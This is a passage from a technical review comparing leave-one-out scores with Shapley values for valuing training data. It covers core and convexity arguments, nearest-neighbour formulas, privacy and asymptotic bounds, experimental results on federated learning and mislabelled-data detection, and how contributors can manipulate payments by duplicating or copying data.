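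If no dividend is negative, the formula for the gap implies that LOO is at least as high as the Shapley value. Czarnecki and colleagues note that such games are a subclass of the convex games. LOO can also exceed the Shapley value in a convex game with a negative dividend. For example, three contributors might be worth nothing alone, 2 in any pair and 5 all together. The dividend of the full coalition is then 5 − 6 = −1, but LOO gives each contributor 3, while the Shapley value gives each 1.67.

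Although the LOO scores in these cases add up to more than v(N), each score is the most its contributor can receive in any division in the core. The core is the set of ways to divide v(N) that give every group at least what it could achieve alone. If i received more than v(N) − v(N without i), the others would get less than they could produce without i. In a convex game the Shapley value is always in the core, so it never exceeds the LOO score. In the two-hospital example, either hospital could receive up to 10, but they could not both receive 10.

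In the running example, the limits are 0, 0 and 6. They add up to only 6, so no division of the 18 points is in the core. Giving A its Shapley value of 5.5 would leave B and C with 12.5 between them, and they could object that they can train an 18-point model without A. This objection is strong if contributors can form smaller groups and each group could earn the full worth of its own model. It is much weaker if a single developer buys from all three.

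### Data that both overlap and complement

Real datasets may overlap on some test cases and complement each other on others, and then neither inequality is certain to hold. A small change in who takes part can reverse which score is larger. Czarnecki and colleagues use a game in which players form pairs, each pair creates one unit of value, and a player left over adds nothing. With four contributors, the total is 2, each LOO score is 1 and each Shapley value is 0.5. If a fifth joins, the total is still 2. Each LOO score falls to 0, because the remaining four can still form two pairs, but each Shapley value falls only to 0.4.

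### Exact formulas for nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour classifiers allow an exact comparison. Treat each of n records as a contributor, and number them from the nearest to the test case to the farthest. Let rᵢ be 1 if record i has the right label for that case and 0 if it has the wrong one, and let utility be the number of right votes among the K nearest records present, divided by K. For n greater than K, the LOO rule described earlier and the Shapley formula that Jia and colleagues give can be written as:

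$$\mathrm{LOO}(i) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{r_i - r_{K+1}}{K} & i \le K \\[2mm] 0 & i > K \end{cases}$$

$$\phi_n = \frac{r_n}{n}, \qquad \phi_i = \phi_{i+1} + \frac{r_i - r_{i+1}}{K}\cdot\frac{\min(K, i)}{i}$$

The Shapley formula starts with the farthest record and works inwards. Two records next to each other in distance order differ in value only if their labels differ, and only through cases where they would vote. If records join in random order, the number of the i − 1 nearer records that join before record i is equally likely to be anything from 0 to i − 1. Record i gets a vote if fewer than K of them have joined, which has probability min(K, i)/i. Sorting the records takes most of the computation. With several test cases, the developer averages the results.

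Suppose there are four records whose labels, from nearest to farthest, are right, right, wrong and right:

| Record | Label | LOO, K = 1 | LOO, K = 2 | Shapley, K = 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | 0.5 | 0.417 |
| 2 | right | 0 | 0.5 | 0.417 |
| 3 | wrong | 0 | 0 | −0.083 |
| 4 | right | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

With K = 1, only the first record votes. Removing it leaves the prediction unchanged because the second record has the same label, so every LOO score is zero. The Shapley values are 1/4 for the fourth record, 1/4 − 1/3 = −0.083 for the third and −0.083 + 1/2 = 0.417 for the second. The first also has a value of 0.417 because it has the same label as the second. The four values add up to 1, the utility of the full set.

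The third record has a negative Shapley value because adding it when only the fourth record is present changes a right prediction to a wrong one. That coalition has a weight of 1/12, and the third record makes no difference in any other coalition. LOO therefore overstates the third record's value. It understates the values of the other three, so this utility is neither submodular nor convex.

Raising K to 2 lifts the first two LOO scores from 0 to 0.5, because the mislabelled third record would now replace whichever of them was removed. The Shapley values in this example are the same for K = 1 and K = 2, because the difference between the values of records i and i + 1 is 1/i whenever i is at least K. LOO is much more sensitive to K because it depends on which record would replace the one removed.

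Zhang and colleagues use a stricter utility, which is 1 if the right label wins the vote and 0 otherwise. Removing a record changes this utility only if the vote is close. With five voters, a three-to-two vote would explain why only three training points in their small example had nonzero LOO scores. They also prove that, with two classes, adding a correctly labelled record never turns a right prediction wrong, and adding a mislabelled one never turns a wrong prediction right. So LOO and the Shapley value cannot have opposite signs for any record here, unlike for Y.

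### Which score predicts usefulness in a new dataset

Jia and colleagues also ask whether the scores predict how useful a record would be among different data. They call a score order-preserving for two records if the one with the higher score would also, on average, add more to a random set of records. They prove that, for nearest-neighbour classifiers, the Shapley value is order-preserving for every pair, and LOO only for pairs in which both records are among the K nearest to the test case. The proof assumes that a newly drawn record always has some chance of being farther from the test case than any record in the dataset.

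LOO is less misleading than the theorem suggests, because for a single test case it never puts two records in the wrong order. If a record among the K nearest has a positive LOO score, its label is right, and the cases in the proof show that it adds at least as much to a random set as any record outside the K nearest. If its score is negative, its label is wrong and it adds at most as much. LOO's weakness is that it leaves many records tied, including all four in the example with K = 1.

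Ties become more serious when the developer averages scores over test cases. One record may be slightly more useful than another on a case where their LOO scores differ, but far less useful on cases where both score zero. LOO would then rank them in the wrong order. For several test cases, the theorem's guarantee covers only pairs of records whose order is the same on every case.

The Shapley part of the proof also has a gap. It compares records with different labels, but records 1 and 4 have the same label and different Shapley values. Record 1 would add more than record 4 on average only if the random set sometimes contained mislabelled records that fell between them. If new data never contained such records, the two would be equally useful.

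### Limits under differential privacy

Another argument for the Shapley value concerns models trained to protect privacy. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if replacing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. Such training is designed to hide the effect of single records, which makes good records hard to tell from bad ones.

Jia and colleagues limit how far apart the scores can be when utility is minus the average test loss and each loss lies between 0 and 1. Let ε(k) and δ(k) describe the privacy of training on k records, and let ε′(k) = e^ε(k) − 1 + e^ε(k) δ(k). For any two of n records, the limits are

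$$\mathrm{LOO}(i) - \mathrm{LOO}(j) \le \varepsilon'(n-1), \qquad \phi_i - \phi_j \le \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\varepsilon'(k)$$

The theorem states these limits for the scores themselves, but the proof establishes them for differences between scores. With typical private training methods, the privacy guarantee is weaker on smaller datasets, so ε′(k) falls as k grows. The Shapley limit averages over all dataset sizes, so it is higher than the leave-one-out limit.

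A similar result covers stable learning algorithms, for which removing one of k records changes the loss on any case by at most C/k, where C is a constant. The limits are C/(n − 1) for LOO and C(1 + log(n − 1))/(n − 1) for Shapley, where log is the natural logarithm. Both proofs count replacing a record as one change, but it is a removal and an addition, so the stability limits should probably be twice as large, which would leave their ratio the same.

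Jia and colleagues conclude from these limits that the Shapley value has a better chance of distinguishing good data from bad, but the actual difference between two contributors' scores can still be larger under LOO. Suppose contributors A and B are worth 10 together and nothing apart, and contributor E has useless data. This utility satisfies the stability condition with C = 30, so the limit on the difference between A's and E's scores is 15 under LOO and about 25.4 under Shapley. The actual difference is 10 under LOO and 5 under Shapley.

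The privacy limits are also of little use for large contributors. Replacing c records multiplies ε by c, so the limit grows exponentially with c. If ε is 0.01 and δ is negligible, the limit is about 0.01 for a single record but 1.72 for a contributor with 100 records. When losses lie between 0 and 1, utilities can't differ by more than 1 anyway, so a limit of 1.72 adds no information.

### How the gap grows with many contributors

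With many contributors, the gap between the two scores can follow a simple pattern. In *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026) keep one contributor's dataset fixed and let the total number of contributors, I, grow. The other contributors are drawn independently from one population of data sources, which may be of different types, and no dataset exceeds a fixed maximum size.

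Their main assumption is that utility depends only on the mix of the pooled data. Each record has a list of numerical features, bounded in size, and utility is a smooth function of the pool's average features. Duplicating every record doesn't change the average, so it doesn't change the utility.

Suppose contributor i has mᵢ records and the others have m̄ on average. When i joins k others, i's records make up about mᵢ/(k m̄) of the pool if k is large, and they shift its average by that fraction of the distance towards i's own average. Let cᵢ be the rate at which utility changes in that direction, starting from the population's average mix. Contributor i's marginal contribution is then about mᵢcᵢ/(k m̄). Averaging over coalition sizes gives the leading term of the Shapley value:

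$$\phi_i \approx \frac{m_i c_i}{\bar m}\cdot\frac{1}{I}\left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac{1}{I-1}\right)$$

The sum in brackets grows like log I, so the Shapley value shrinks like (log I)/I if cᵢ is not zero. Tamine and colleagues prove that the average error of this approximation shrinks at least as fast as 1/I.

They do not analyse LOO, but its behaviour follows from the same expansion. LOO is the marginal contribution to the other I − 1 contributors, so setting k = I − 1 gives

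$$\mathrm{LOO}(i) \approx \frac{m_i c_i}{\bar m}\cdot\frac{1}{I-1}$$

The paper's bounds imply that the average error here shrinks at least as fast as 1/I^1.5. The leave-one-out (LOO) score therefore shrinks like 1/I, and its leading term contains the same signal, mᵢcᵢ, as the Shapley value's. Based on the ratio of the two leading terms, the Shapley value is about 5.1 times the LOO score with 100 contributors and 7.5 times with 1,000.

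These ratios are rough because the error in the Shapley approximation may be as large as the LOO score itself. The true ratio could differ from 5.1 by 1 or 2, or by more. The error relative to the Shapley value shrinks only as 1/log I, so going from 100 contributors to 10,000 only halves it. If a contributor's data shift the mix in a harmful direction, both scores are negative, and the LOO score is higher because it is nearer zero.

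Since the ratio of the leading terms is the same for every contributor, the two rankings tend to agree. They can still differ for contributors whose scores are close. Suppose there are 100 contributors and all scores are multiplied by 100. If P has a signal of 1 and no Shapley error, its scores are about 1.0 for LOO and 5.1 for Shapley. If Q has a signal of 0.9 and a Shapley error of 1, its scores are about 0.9 and 5.6, so Q ranks below P by LOO but above it by Shapley. Experiments with trained models show how often the rankings agree in practice.

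Tamine and colleagues tested their formula on synthetic data with up to 3,500 contributors, comparing it with three estimates of the Shapley value. The estimates moved closer to the formula as the number of contributors grew. However, the researchers built the utility to satisfy the formula's assumptions and gave the fixed contributor an unusual mix of data to make its signal strong. The experiment supports the mathematics but does not show that real training behaves this way.

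The signal measures how a contributor's data differ from the population average, so a contributor with a typical mix has a signal of zero, however many records they have. Suppose 100 contributors all have the same mix, and any one of them is enough for a model worth 10. Each has a LOO score of 0 and a Shapley value of 0.1, so the ratio of 5.1 does not apply. More generally, the signals average to zero across the population, so the leading terms largely cancel when added up. Most of the model's total worth therefore comes from the part of the Shapley value that the formula treats as error.

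In most real training, more data helps even when the mix stays the same, so the ratio of Shapley value to LOO score can be much larger. Suppose k equally useful contributors produce a gain of 20 − 20/√(k + 1) points. With 100 contributors, each has a Shapley value of about 0.18 and a LOO score of about 0.01, so the ratio is about 18. With 1,000 contributors, the ratio is about 61.

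## How closely leave-one-out tracks the Shapley value in experiments

The leave-one-out score (LOO) can equal, exceed or fall short of the Shapley value, so the size of the gap on real data has to be measured by experiment. Some researchers have compared LOO scores directly with Shapley values, which matters to a developer who wants Shapley-style payments with less computation. Others have used both scores for a task, such as finding mislabelled records or choosing which data to keep, and compared the results. LOO can match the Shapley value poorly and still do well at the task. In the earlier example where C's data add 3 points to any coalition, C ranks first by LOO and last by Shapley value, but choosing by LOO gives the developer the better pair.

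### Measuring agreement

Most of the direct comparisons use Spearman's rank correlation. If dᵢ is the difference between contributor i's positions in the two rankings, and there are no ties, the correlation is

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. With nine contributors, a correlation of 0.75 means that contributors are typically about 1.8 places out of position, and 0.48 means about 2.6 places. A random order would put them about 3.7 places out. Every position counts equally, so swapping the top two contributors lowers the correlation by the same amount as swapping the bottom two.

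Scores that rank clients correctly can still lead to a bad division of money. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues give an example in which two sets of scores rank three clients identically: 0.01, 0.02 and 0.97 in one set, and 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35 in the other. If the clients share $10,000 in proportion to their scores, they receive $100, $200 and $9,700 under the first set, and $3,200, $3,300 and $3,500 under the second.

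For this reason they also measure the distance between normalised scores. They subtract the lowest score in a set from every score in it and divide the results by their mean. They then take the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two normalised sets, which gives a distance of about 1.02 in this example.

Subtracting the lowest score can hide a large difference in payments. In the running example, the LOO scores of 0, 0 and 6 and the Shapley values of 5.5, 5.5 and 7 both become 0, 0 and 3 after subtraction and rescaling, so the distance between them is zero and the rankings agree. Yet if the contributors divide $18,000 in proportion to their original scores, C receives all of it under LOO and $7,000 under the Shapley value. A developer considering paying by LOO should compare each contributor's share of the total original score under the two methods.

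### Nine clients with unlike data

The most direct comparison is in Jaramillo Velez and colleagues' *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, from February 2026. They used four image datasets: skin lesions (ISIC2019), brain scans (Brain-MRI), tissue samples that may contain cancer (PatchCamelyon) and everyday photographs (CIFAR-10). They divided each dataset randomly among nine clients so that each had a different mix of classes, and ran each experiment ten times.

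To find the Shapley values, the researchers trained a federated model from scratch for each of the 511 non-empty coalitions of the nine clients. They calculated each client's leave-one-out score by subtracting its update from the combined model in the tenth round of training. They also tested a per-round Shapley value, which needs only one training run. This method evaluates every subset of the clients' updates in each round and averages the results over the rounds.

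The table shows how closely LOO and the per-round value matched the Shapley values from full retraining.

| Dataset | LOO: rank correlation | LOO: distance | Per-round Shapley: rank correlation | Per-round Shapley: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 0.741 | 1.384 | 0.990 | 0.024 |
| Brain-MRI | 0.517 | 1.660 | 0.982 | 0.191 |
| PatchCamelyon | 0.749 | 1.843 | 0.966 | 0.161 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.483 | 1.850 | 0.996 | 0.025 |

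LOO's rankings were much better than random but still differed substantially from the Shapley rankings. If the nine clients shared $10,000 in proportion to their normalised scores, the average payment would be $1,111. A distance of 1.384 would then correspond to a typical error of about $510 per client, and 1.850 to about $690. For the per-round Shapley value, the typical error would be between $9 and $71. Both rankings and distances are needed to assess LOO, because it ranked the clients about equally well on ISIC2019 and PatchCamelyon, but its distance was a third larger on PatchCamelyon.

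Part of the gap between the LOO and Shapley rankings may come from how Jaramillo Velez and colleagues calculated LOO. They used a single round, while the Shapley values reflect the whole of training, and they subtracted the client's update, which is not equivalent to retraining without the client. Using a single round cannot explain the whole gap, because two other scores they computed from the same round came closer to the Shapley rankings.

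The paper does not report a comparison with standard LOO scores, so its results are evidence about one federated shortcut more than about LOO in general. The comparison would have needed no extra training, because the 511 coalitions include the full one and the nine that leave out a single client, which are all that LOO requires.

### Number of clients, training round and similarity of data

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues also compared LOO with the per-round Shapley value, varying the conditions one at a time. The table shows how the rank correlation changed between the two ends of each range.

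| Dataset | From 6 to 15 clients | From round 5 to round 15 | From least to most similar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 0.862 to 0.682 | 0.735 to 0.905 | 0.868 to 0.822 |
| Brain-MRI | 0.932 to 0.612 | 0.731 to 0.900 | 0.801 to 0.677 |
| PatchCamelyon | 0.737 to 0.512 | 0.311 to 0.803 | 0.757 to 0.534 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.793 to 0.431 | 0.606 to 0.829 | 0.880 to 0.648 |

Each change goes in the same direction on all four datasets, so the trends are more trustworthy than the individual figures, some of which are inconsistent with each other. With nine clients on CIFAR-10, LOO had a correlation of 0.684 with the per-round Shapley value and 0.483 with the retrained one, while the two Shapley rankings had a correlation of 0.996 with each other. If all three figures came from the same runs, the first could be no higher than about 0.56. They probably come from different runs, so a difference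 of 0.1 or 0.2 between two entries may be due to chance.

Agreement between LOO and the Shapley value fell as the number of clients rose. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues attribute this to the growing number of coalitions that LOO ignores. But they divided the same dataset among more clients, so each client held less data. This could also have reduced agreement, because smaller contributions are harder to rank. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

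Agreement rose in later rounds, which Jaramillo Velez and colleagues expected because contributions are easier to assess once the model has converged. A server that can score only one round should therefore choose a late one, at least in a federation like this, where every client takes part in every round with the same data.

The effect of similarity between clients' data is harder to interpret. LOO agreed less well with the per-round Shapley value when the data were more alike. However, the earlier *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Pejó, Tótth and Biczók, 2020), which shares two authors with the paper, states that a federated version of LOO approximates a per-round Shapley value well when clients' data are alike. It cites *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning* (Wang, Rausch and colleagues, 2020), which defines both scores and adds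 each of them up over all the rounds.

The two accounts can both be right. Adding up LOO over every round uses far more information than using a single round. LOO scores can also be close to Shapley values even when the two rank clients differently. Suppose three similar clients should receive $3,200, $3,300 and $3,500 under the Shapley value, and LOO pays them $3,300, $3,500 and $3,200. No payment is off by more than $300, but the rank correlation is −0.5. A low rank correlation may therefore do little harm when clients are nearly interchangeable. The 2026 experiments also did not test identical mixes of classes in this comparison, and clients had noticeably different data even in the most similar setting.

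Pejó and colleagues ran a test in which they knew the correct order of the clients. They divided images evenly at random among 5, 25 or 100 clients, then replaced some of the labels with random ones. The share of replaced labels fell in equal steps from 100% for the worst client to none for the best. LOO recovered this order better than their own method, which uses only combined updates. They were somewhat surprised that LOO did not recover it perfectly. With 100 clients, however, the share differed by only about one percentage point between neighbours in the order, so some mistakes were likely.

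### Finding mislabelled data

A wrong label usually makes a model worse, so a useful score should be low for mislabelled records. Researchers test this by deliberately mislabelling some records, scoring every record and checking the lowest-scoring ones. Almost all of these experiments score single records, not whole contributors.

In 2019, Ghorbani and Zou compared ways of ordering records to check for wrong labels, using three datasets, each with a different type of model. Checking records in order of Shapley value found the wrong labels soonest every time. Leave-one-out scores worked reasonably well with logistic regression, but with the other two models they were about as good as checking records at random.

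Wang and Jia repeated the test on 13 datasets with neural networks. They changed 10% of the labels and flagged the 10% of records with the lowest scores. They report the F1 score, which here equals the fraction of wrong labels found because the number of flagged records matches the number of mislabelled ones. Random flagging would score about 0.10.

LOO scored between 0.07 and 0.17, averaging 0.12, so it was hardly better than chance. The Shapley value scored between 0.12 and 0.65, averaging 0.35. LOO was ahead on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images), but by less than one and a half standard errors. The Shapley value's advantage came almost entirely from the nine smaller datasets. It also did poorly on the four with the most training records, scoring between 0.12 and 0.15 on each.

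Wang and Jia also used the scores to decide how often each record should appear in training, then measured the resulting model's accuracy. Six of the 13 datasets illustrate the range of results.

| Dataset | F1, LOO | F1, Shapley | Accuracy, LOO weights | Accuracy, Shapley weights | Accuracy, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.165 | 0.135 | 0.708 | 0.740 | 0.733 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.164 | 0.135 | 0.584 | 0.581 | 0.586 |
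| CIFAR-10 | 0.086 | 0.152 | 0.618 | 0.635 | 0.609 |
| Fraud | 0.157 | 0.650 | 0.907 | 0.899 | 0.906 |
| Wind | 0.073 | 0.570 | 0.828 | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| 2DPlanes | 0.153 | 0.512 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.829 |

The two scores were much closer in this second task. Shapley weights gave the more accurate model on eight of the 13 datasets, LOO weights on four, and they tied on one. The largest difference was 3.2 percentage points, on MNIST. LOO weights gave slightly better accuracy on Fraud and Wind, where the Shapley value had its biggest lead in finding wrong labels. Success at finding wrong labels is therefore a poor guide to how well a score works for weighting data.

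Training noise is one likely reason for LOO's weak results with neural networks, since it makes LOO rankings of single records almost random from run to run. But LOO also did badly in a benchmark that used logistic regression, which has little or no such noise. *OpenDataVal* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 scoring methods on training sets of 1,000 records, with 50 repetitions. One test changed between 5% and 20% of the labels, and another added random errors to the inputs. LOO was about as good as random scores at finding either kind of fault, and the Shapley value was better than random at both.

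This suggests that the signal itself is weak, as Kwon and Zou's measurements of large coalitions also indicated. Removing one record in 1,000 often changes no predictions, in which case good and bad records both score zero. The benchmark may have made these ties more damaging, because Jiang and colleagues split the records into two clusters by score and treated the lower cluster as faulty. It is unclear why LOO did better with logistic regression in Ghorbani and Zou's test.

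Jaramillo Velez and colleagues ran one of the few tests on whole contributors. Eight of their nine clients were honest and had similar data, and the ninth trained on wrong labels. In ten experiments on CIFAR-10 and ISIC2019, the per-round Shapley value gave the dishonest client the lowest score more often than LOO did. When the clients had different amounts of label noise and the server weighted their updates by their scores, the Shapley value also produced better models. These LOO scores again came from subtracting updates, so LOO scores computed by retraining might do better.

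### Removing and adding data

Another common test removes the highest-scoring records first and retrains the model as it goes. If the scores are informative, accuracy should fall quickly. In Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, LOO was slightly better than random on this test, and the Shapley value was among the best methods. They also built up training sets by adding the lowest-scoring records first. If the scores are good, accuracy should stay low for as long as possible. LOO beat random here too, but the Shapley value again did better.

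Ghorbani and Zou tested the scores on a more practical task, deciding what new data to collect. They scored 1,000 patients whose records had trained a model to predict cancer. They then trained a second model to predict a patient's score from the patient's record, and used it to choose among 2,000 new patients. The cancer model's accuracy rose faster when they added patients with high predicted Shapley values than when they chose patients by LOO or at random.

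Jia and colleagues found that Shapley-based scores outperformed LOO across a range of tasks, including shrinking a dataset and adapting a model to a new source of data. In one adaptation experiment, they trained a logistic regression model on 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and tested it on digits from the USPS collection. They scored the training images by their usefulness for USPS, then retrained using only the images with positive scores. Accuracy rose from 31.7% to 44.9% with estimated Shapley values, but fell to 29.4% with LOO. When they instead trained on USPS and tested on MNIST, accuracy rose from 23.35% to 29.55% with Shapley and only to 23.53% with LOO.

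Keeping only data with positive scores puts LOO at a particular disadvantage, because it discards useful data with LOO scores of zero, such as A's and B's. Discarding only data with negative scores would avoid this.

### When Shapley values do no better than random

In experiments so far, the Shapley value seems to be a better guide than leave-one-out scores, but many of these experiments use deliberately damaged data, and its advantage over random selection can disappear on clean data. In *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained logistic regression models on the records with the highest Shapley values and compared them with models trained on random subsets of the same size. With clean labels, the Shapley selection was sometimes slightly better than the average random subset and sometimes worse, and it was well below the best of the 50,000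 random subsets they tried at each size. When many labels were wrong, it matched or beat the best random subset.

They attribute this to the information that a set of scores leaves out. A utility for n contributors assigns a number to each of the 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty coalitions, and the Shapley values reduce these to n numbers, so very different utilities can produce the same values. In their example, a test set covers three sources of data equally. In one case, each of three clients holds data from a different source. In the other, clients 1 and 2 each hold data from the first two sources, and client 3 holds data from the third.

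| | Shapley values | LOO scores | Utility of clients 1 and 2 | Utility of clients 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different sources | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Clients 1 and 2 hold the same data | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 0, 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

In the second case, a developer who can keep two clients should keep client 3 and one of the others, but the Shapley values do not show this. LOO does distinguish the cases here, because it gives the duplicated clients a score of zero.

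LOO has the same problem with other utilities. Suppose any two of three contributors are enough for a model worth 10. If A's data alone are worth 10 and B's alone are worth nothing, all three LOO scores are zero. They are still zero if A and B are swapped, so the developer cannot use LOO to decide which of the two to keep if only one contributor can stay.

Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a developer knows only the Shapley values and assumes nothing about the utility, no rule for choosing the higher-utility of two datasets has a better worst-case guarantee than a coin toss. They extend the result to other semivalues, including LOO and the Banzhaf value. Tian and colleagues point out that the theorem covers every conceivable utility, while real training produces a much narrower range. The good results on noisy data support this objection.

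Wang and colleagues also describe a case in which choosing the k records with the highest Shapley values always gives the best possible set of that size. In this case, the dataset contains k clean records and some bad ones, and replacing a bad record with a clean one never makes any coalition worse.

LOO has almost the same guarantee. If a clean record adds at least as much as a bad one to every coalition, it also does so for the coalition of all the other records, so its LOO score cannot be lower. But LOO fails strict desirability, so the two records may tie, and chance or training noise then decides their order. This is consistent with LOO's near-random results at finding wrong labels.

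In 2026, Tian and colleagues confirmed that selecting records by Shapley value can do worse than selecting them at random on datasets without added noise, and that it improves as label noise increases. They attribute the poor results to the fact that accuracy combines many kinds of test case. Two records may have equal Shapley values because each helps with a different kind. Once the developer has covered one kind, only the record that helps with the other is still useful, and a single score per record cannot reflect this change.

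Their remedy is to calculate separate Shapley values for each test case, then choose records one at a time, giving less credit for test cases that the chosen records already cover well. This beat random selection and ordinary Shapley selection at every size they tested. The same procedure did worse with LOO scores than with Shapley or Banzhaf values. Choosing records for what they add to those already selected corrected a weakness that all these scores have when used alone.

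### Comparisons that are still missing

None of these experiments compares LOO with the Shapley value for a large language model trained on the data of many real contributors. The largest model Tian and colleagues tested is Llama-2-7B, a 2023 language model far smaller than today's leading systems. To their knowledge, it matches the largest scale in related research on estimating Shapley values efficiently. They fine-tuned it on a standard dataset, scored individual examples and used an approximation that avoids repeated retraining.

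Jaramillo Velez and colleagues created the clients in their experiments by splitting one dataset among at most 15 clients. Real publishers or hospitals may differ much more in size, and some may hold copies of the same material. Both differences could change the results, since LOO gives duplicated data no credit but can clearly measure a large and distinctive contribution. Ghorbani and Zou scored 22 real health centres but reported only Shapley values for them.

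An exact comparison for 20 publishers would take more than a million training runs, which is impractical for a large model. A study of five publishers would be feasible because they form only 32 coalitions. A developer could train a small language model on each coalition's data, repeating each run a few times to measure noise. The developer could then calculate both the exact Shapley values and the standard LOO scores, and see how much each publisher's share of a payment depends on which one is used.

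## How contributors can manipulate each score

When scores determine payments, contributors have a reason to raise their scores without improving their data. They can submit the same data under several names, divide or combine datasets, exaggerate their costs or, in some federated systems, report a false score. Some tactics that increase a contributor's payment under the Shapley value reduce it under leave-one-out (LOO), and vice versa.

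### Entering the same data twice

Han and colleagues analyse a contributor who enters one dataset under several identities and collects the total of their scores. They assume that the utility is submodular and that a copy adds nothing to a coalition that already has the data. They prove that, under these assumptions, copying never raises the contributor's LOO total, which tends to zero as the number of copies grows. Their formula gives zero from the first copy onwards, because removing one identity leaves the same data under another. The Shapley total never falls as copies are added, and it approaches the utility of the contributor's data alone.

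Here is what happens when C enters its data more than once in the running example:

| Identities C uses | C's LOO total | C's Shapley total | A and B's combined Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| 2 | 0 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 7.8 | 10.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| limit | 0 | 9 | 9 |

C's data add 9 points if they arrive before both A's and B's, and 6 points otherwise. With m identities, C arrives first with probability m/(m + 2), so its total Shapley value is 6 + 3m/(m + 2).

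A has more to gain than C, because it can also take credit from B. A second identity raises A's Shapley total from 5.5 to 7.5, and lowers B's from 5.5 to 3.75 and C's from 7 to 6.75. If B then does the same, A and B each get 5.7 and C gets 6.6. If C follows, all three totals return to their original values, but the developer has to score six contributors instead of three and evaluate 64 coalitions instead of eight.

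Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), in *A Marketplace for Data*, proposed robustness to replication as an extra fairness requirement for goods that can be copied freely. In their example, two sellers offer identical data and each receives half the revenue. If one seller adds a copy, that seller receives two thirds. This follows from symmetry and efficiency alone, because the three identical datasets must split the whole revenue equally. Any score that meets both axioms has the same weakness. LOO avoids it because it does not satisfy efficiency, and in this example all three datasets score zero.

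Restoring efficiency can bring the problem back in a worse form. Under the adjustment that shares LOO's unassigned points equally, a contributor with useless data could join the running example under ten names and collect 9.2 of the 18 points. The Shapley value gives useless data nothing, however many names the contributor uses.

*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek, 2019) tested copying on handwritten digits. An honest party held images of 0 and 8, and a second party held images of 2 and 8 and entered up to four copies of them. The parties trained a logistic regression model to recognise all three digits. With more copies, the copier's combined Shapley value rose and the honest party's fell.

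Han and colleagues ran similar tests with neural networks on forest-cover records and two image collections. Copies added almost nothing once a coalition was larger than the number of honest contributors, which supports the assumption behind the theorem. The copier's share of the total payment rose in every test under the Shapley value, but changed erratically under LOO because of randomness in training.

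Copiers can exploit that randomness in a way the theorem does not cover. Suppose a developer trains each model once, with the 0.3-point standard deviation used earlier, and pays for positive scores without charging for negative ones. A copy whose true score is zero then earns about 0.17 points on average. C would lose by copying, because it would need about 36 identities to recover its honest 6 points. A's honest score is zero, so it gives up nothing by copying, and ten identities would earn it about 1.7 points. Paying only for scores clearly above zero removes most of this gain.

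The proof also requires that marginal contributions are never negative. In the earlier example of X and Y, whose data conflict, Y's LOO score is −3. If Y enters its data twice, both copies score zero, because when either is removed, the other still causes the same damage. A developer who uses LOO to find harmful data would then miss Y's data.

A copier might add a little noise to each copy to avoid detection. Han and colleagues show that if each altered copy adds at most ε to the value of a coalition that already has another, altering the copies adds at most ε per identity to the copier's total score. With ε at 0.1 points, ten altered copies of C's data would score at most 1 point in total under LOO, compared with 6 for a single honest entry. But the limit on the total grows with the number of identities, so it offers little protection when contributors can create identities freely.

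### Copying someone else's data

LOO discourages contributors from copying their own data, but it doesn't protect them from copying by others. If a rival obtains C's data and enters them under a new name, C's LOO score falls from 6 to 0, and the rival also scores 0. Under the Shapley value, C's score would fall from 7 to 3.75 and the rival would also receive 3.75, so C would lose less, but the rival would gain from copying.

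The rival can also profit under LOO if the developer divides a fixed budget. Suppose F joins the running example with data unlike anyone else's and receives a LOO score of 3, and the developer divides $9,000 in proportion to the scores. C receives $6,000 and F receives $3,000. If F enters a copy of C's data under a false name, C's score drops to zero and F receives the full $9,000.

Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023), in *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets*, raise a similar objection to the remedy in *A Marketplace for Data*, which reduces payments for data that resemble other data. The remedy leaves some revenue unallocated and does not stop "spiteful" sellers, who accept a loss to reduce a rival's income. LOO has both problems in an extreme form, since one exact copy removes the victim's entire payment. The paper's solution changes how the market evaluates a model when some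 input columns are missing. It suits sellers who supply different measurements of the same cases, such as wind data for a power forecast, but not every kind of contributor.

An honest newcomer who happens to hold the same data as C harms C as much as one who stole it, and the developer cannot use the scores to distinguish the two cases. C's income therefore depends on nobody else having its data, which is hard to guarantee for anything published on the web.

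Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Faithful Group Shapley Value* that LOO and the Banzhaf value are open to "pure infringers", who copy valuable data and contribute nothing original. For LOO, this is only partly right when the copies are exact, because the infringer scores zero. The copying still harms the victim, whose score also falls to zero.

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rethinking Data Value* that, under the Shapley value, a broker who duplicates every contributor's data captures half of the total value. In the running example, a broker who entered copies of all three datasets as three separate contributors would receive 9 of the 18 points, compared with 6.75 for entering them as a single contributor. Under LOO, everyone would score zero, including the broker.

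One remedy is to average only over joining orders in which the originals come before the copies. The broker then receives nothing, and A, B and C keep 5.5, 5.5 and 7. But the developer has to know which data are original. If it wrongly classed B's data as a copy of A's, B would get 0, A would get 10.5 and C would get 7.5. Deleting duplicates before scoring also requires the developer to decide who should keep the credit.

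### Splitting one dataset among several identities

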